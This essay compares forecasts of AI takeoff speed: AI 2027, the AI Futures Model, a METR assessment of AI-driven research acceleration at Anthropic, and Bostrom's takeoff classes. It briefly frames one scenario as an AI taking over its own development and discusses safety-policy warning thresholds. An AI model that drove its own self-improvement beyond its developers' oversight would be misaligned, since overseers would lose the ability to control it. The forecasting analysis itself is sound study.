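The AI Futures Project made its forecast much more specific by writing a story. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, describe a fictional company whose AI gradually takes over its own development. They drew on trends, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The main steps are:

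| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date in the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Do the best engineers' coding work, faster and more cheaply | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Do all AI research better than people | Mid-2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Do every cognitive task much better than the best person | December 2027 to March 2028 |

The last date is from Digit.fyi, a technology news site. The whole sequence takes 9 to 12 months. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander's announcement of the project, AI passes human level in mid-2027 and becomes superintelligent by early 2028. If human level means roughly Bostrom's baseline, the transition from there to superintelligence lasts six to nine months.

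The forecasters' median estimates were later than these dates, although 2027 was their single most likely year. Alexander suggested treating the scenario as faster than about 80% of the possibilities.

The group estimated how long people would need to get from each milestone to the next without AI, then divided that time by how much AI would speed up the research. If people alone would need five years and AI made research ten times as fast, the step would take six months. The speed-up grows during each step, so the group used a simulation.

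In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the AI 2027 scenario had predicted. At that pace, the takeoff would last about 18 months, from late 2027 to mid-2029. They later revised the 65% figure to about 75%.

### Eighteen months, give or take years

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its method with the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which divides the path to superintelligence into three stages. AI first becomes an Automated Coder, able to replace a company's entire coding staff. It then acquires "research taste", the skill of choosing good research directions and experiments and learning from the results. When its taste matches that of the best human researcher, it is a superhuman AI researcher, and people are no longer needed for AI research. In the third stage, AI improves itself.

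How long the third stage lasts depends largely on whether each doubling in AI's contribution to research takes more or less time than the one before. In the model behind *AI 2027*, each doubling took about 70% as long as the last. In the median case of the newer model, if only research taste improved, each would take 20% longer. Suppose the first doubling takes two months. Ten doublings then take:

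- with the old ratio, 2 × (1 − 0.7¹⁰) ÷ 0.3 = 6.5 months
- with the new ratio, 2 × (1.2¹⁰ − 1) ÷ 0.2 = 52 months, or over four years

The forecasters are very unsure which is right. Doublings get faster in 38% of their simulations, and in 17% they speed up at least as much as in *AI 2027*. Their model also includes growth in computing power, which keeps AI improving even when its research taste alone wouldn't. This partly answers Yudkowsky's claim that self-improvement should either stall or run away, because a company that keeps buying chips can produce a takeoff in between.

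Eli Lifland gave a 30% chance that AI would take less than a year to go from Automated Coder to superintelligence, and a 60% chance that it would take less than three years. The model's figures were 26% and 43%. Lifland raised them mainly because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip production and the wider economy.

The group's 18-month estimate, which Gan used to model slowdowns, covers the shorter period from Automated Coder to TED-AI and assumes that companies go at full speed. It is a judgment that draws on this kind of modelling, so it is best read with Lifland's wide range in mind.

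A change in the forecast start date doesn't necessarily change how long the takeoff is expected to last. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, mostly because AI was improving at coding faster than they had expected. In their model, though, earlier takeoffs tend to be faster, since the same assumptions speed up progress before and after full automation. Kokotajlo wasn't sure about this, as he thought a later takeoff might be extremely fast because companies would have accumulated so much computing power by then. That case is much like Bostrom's late start and short takeoff.

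### What METR measured at Anthropic

At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo didn't expect much evidence about takeoff speeds in 2026. The best evidence so far came just over ten months later, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the work. Over eleven weeks, a team equivalent to two and a half full-time people examined internal data and held about fifteen interviews. They used Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability score to compare progress since October 2025 with progress between March 2024 and October 2025:

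| Estimate | Recent pace as a multiple of the earlier one |
|---|---|
| Main result | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range under other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 |

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, AI accounted for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and by itself would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier one. With the lowest estimate of 1.1, the same calculation gives 1.08, a negligible increase.

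Outsiders can't check much of this. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that many of the tasks had clear answers, so AI may not be improving as quickly at messier work.

The result still surprised people who follow the subject closely. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR also found no clear bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further.

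Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that doubling overall progress requires much more than doubling researchers' output. Progress comes from better software and more computing power. If software supplied half of the earlier progress and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total (0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2). If software supplied two thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast.

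Researchers also need computers for their experiments. If experiments and labour matter equally, tripling the pace of software progress with the same growth in computing power takes nine times as much effective labour, because the pace rises with the square root of labour. Cotra allows for a range of four to nine times, then raises the estimate to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. She compares a tenfold speed-up to researchers living through ten days for every day outside. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about twelve times.

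This bears on step 5 of Bostrom's argument, where one possibility was that the crossover is close. By Cotra's estimate, AI already supplies the equivalent of most of the research labour at Anthropic. Its share of the results is smaller. If AI adds 0.72 to a pace that would otherwise be 1.18, it accounts for 38% of progress. Whether Anthropic has reached the crossover depends on whether "mainly" refers to labour or results, but either measure makes Grace's doubts about how close the crossover is look less persuasive than they did in 2014.

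### The November 2026 update

Five days after the assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35% to 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expects the fastest progress, had given only a 50% chance that the superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029.

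They used several methods to estimate when that researcher would arrive:

| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in staff's reported speed-up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend AI's growing contribution per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
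| Davidson's simple model of software improving itself | Some time in 2027 |
| Full model, keeping only simulations that match METR's result | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of these methods depend on information from one company, Anthropic. If its staff overestimate how much AI helps them, or its models have improved more on tests than in real work, several of the forecasts will be wrong at once.

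The February date needs particular caution. Lifland and colleagues ran many simulations and kept only those in which AI had sped up progress 1.7 times by November 2026. Even under Kokotajlo's assumptions, fewer than 4% of the simulations had reached that level by then. When most of a model's simulations are wrong, the few that match one observation may match it for the wrong reason. The predicted date is later if the simulations must also match an estimated speed-up of 1.2 times in May. The forecasters haven't yet worked out why their model was so far off.

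Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, objects to extending the chart of Anthropic's automated tasks. He argues that AI can take over every task people know how to specify and still leave them with the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to formalize. A year ago, many people thought software output would explode once AI wrote nearly all the code. Many teams have now reached that point, but they release software only moderately faster and still need engineers.

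That is good evidence against using a rising share of automated tasks to predict when full automation will arrive. It is weaker evidence against METR's result, because METR measured how fast the models improved, not how many tasks people delegated. Mowshowitz takes a position between the two and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

The update mostly forecasts dates, so the length of its takeoff must be estimated by subtracting one date from another. Bodkin's article, described below, gives the group's median date for TED-AI as July 2027, five months after the February date. This estimate is rough, because the two dates may come from different sets of simulations, and the difference between two medians isn't necessarily the median difference.

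### If research judgment improves slowly

Ron Bodkin changed one assumption in the group's model and got a much later date. In a LessWrong article on 18 November 2026, Bodkin divides research taste into two skills, called transfer and validity. Transfer is choosing small experiments whose results also hold at a larger scale. Validity is making sure that a better score means a better AI in real use.

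Suppose a small experiment improves a score by 10 points. If 80% of the gain carries over to full scale and half of that is useful in practice, the real gain is 4 points. If all of it carried over, the real gain would be 5 points. After that, better judgment could help only by increasing the share that is useful in practice.

AI can practise transfer easily, because a company can run the larger experiment and check the result. Validity is much harder to practise, because it may take months of real use to find out that a model had learned to do well on the test without becoming more useful. Bodkin therefore assumes that, for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, AI's taste improves by 3 standard deviations for transfer and 0.5 for validity.

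With these numbers, TED-AI arrives in February 2029. If both skills improve by 3 standard deviations, it arrives in June 2027, almost the same date as in the AI Futures Project's forecast.

The figure of 0.5 is an assumption, and nobody has measured how quickly AI acquires this kind of judgment. But making validity improve only a sixth as fast delays TED-AI by 20 months. The wait from November 2026 grows from 7 months to 27, less than four times as long, while other improvements continue to compound. This model would produce a slow takeoff only if there were a much more serious obstacle than the one Bodkin describes.

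### The intervals and the 2014 classes

The forecasts measure different stretches of AI development, but one can still ask which class each interval would belong to if it were a whole takeoff:

| Forecast | Start | End | Central estimate | Range or alternative | Class by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–2013 | AI does most professions as well as a typical person | AI greatly surpasses every person in most professions | Between 2 and 30 years | 10% under 2 years, 25% over 30 years or never | Moderate or slow |
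| Davidson, 2023 | AI could do 20% of cognitive tasks | AI could do 100% | 3 years | 10% under 3 months, 20% over 10 years | Moderate |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | Superhuman coder | Artificial superintelligence | 9 to 12 months | About 18 months at 65% of the pace | Moderate |
| Lifland, December 2025 | Automated Coder | Artificial superintelligence | 1 to 3 years | 30% under 1 year, 40% over 3 years | Moderate, possibly slow |
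| AI Futures Project, as Gan reports | Automated Coder | TED-AI | 18 months | No range given | Moderate |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | TED-AI | About 5 months, by subtraction | 35% to 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028 | Moderate |
| Bodkin, November 2026 | Date of the article | TED-AI | 27 months | 7 months if validity improves quickly | Moderate |

None of the central estimates is fast in Bostrom's sense, and only the oldest could easily count as slow. But most of the intervals omit part of the takeoff at both the start and the end, so the last column doesn't classify whole takeoffs.

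TED-AI is well short of strong superintelligence. It only has to match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, whereas strong superintelligence has to exceed the combined ability of humanity by a wide margin. A million copies of TED-AI working together might come much closer, but the milestone doesn't require them. The AI Futures Project's definition of superintelligence is also weaker than strong superintelligence, since it only requires an AI's lead over the best people to be twice their lead over the median professional.

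The beginning is uncertain too. An AI that can replace every programmer at a leading company has probably already matched an average adult at most mental work, so Bostrom's takeoff would have started earlier. The full duration is then:

time from human baseline to Automated Coder + 18 months + time from TED-AI to strong superintelligence

If all three parts belong to the takeoff, it must last at least 18 months and can't be fast. It would last more than five years, the longest gap Bostrom described as shorter than a slow takeoff, only if the two unknown parts took more than three and a half years in total. But if an AI becomes a brilliant programmer while still worse than an average adult at many other things, some of the 18 months would come before the takeoff, which could then be much shorter.

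### What the milestones gain and lose

Forecasts of this kind can be shown to be wrong soon enough for people to learn from the errors. In August, the AI Futures Project's model put the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 times by November below 4%. METR's result contradicted that forecast within three months, and the AI Futures Project changed its forecasts. Nobody could test Bostrom's verdict so quickly, because a moderate takeoff might take years and the classes don't specify anything to check along the way.

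Companies can use similar measures as warnings. Cotra explains that Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is crossed when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. She thinks the company has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early-warning threshold by 15 July, though it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

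Measurements of AI progress sometimes differ. Lifland and Kokotajlo found progress slower than in *AI 2027*, while Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI's contribution to research is five months ahead of that scenario. Both can be right, because the first comparison covers many kinds of prediction and the second covers only how much AI is speeding up its own development.

The milestones have also changed. In April 2025 the group's main starting point was a superhuman coder, by December it was an Automated Coder, and the latest update concentrates on the superhuman AI researcher. Each change had a reason, but a forecast that gets shorter because it starts from a later milestone isn't evidence of a shorter takeoff.

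Some milestones are hard to observe even from inside a company. For example, a superhuman AI researcher exists when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than all its AI ones. No company is likely to make that choice as a test, and people with the same information could disagree about what it would choose.

Bostrom's classes avoid these difficulties because they are based only on how much time people have to respond, which is what a government needs to know. If 18 months pass between Automated Coder and TED-AI, governments may have less than 18 months to respond, because the interval begins with an event inside a company that they may not hear about until later.
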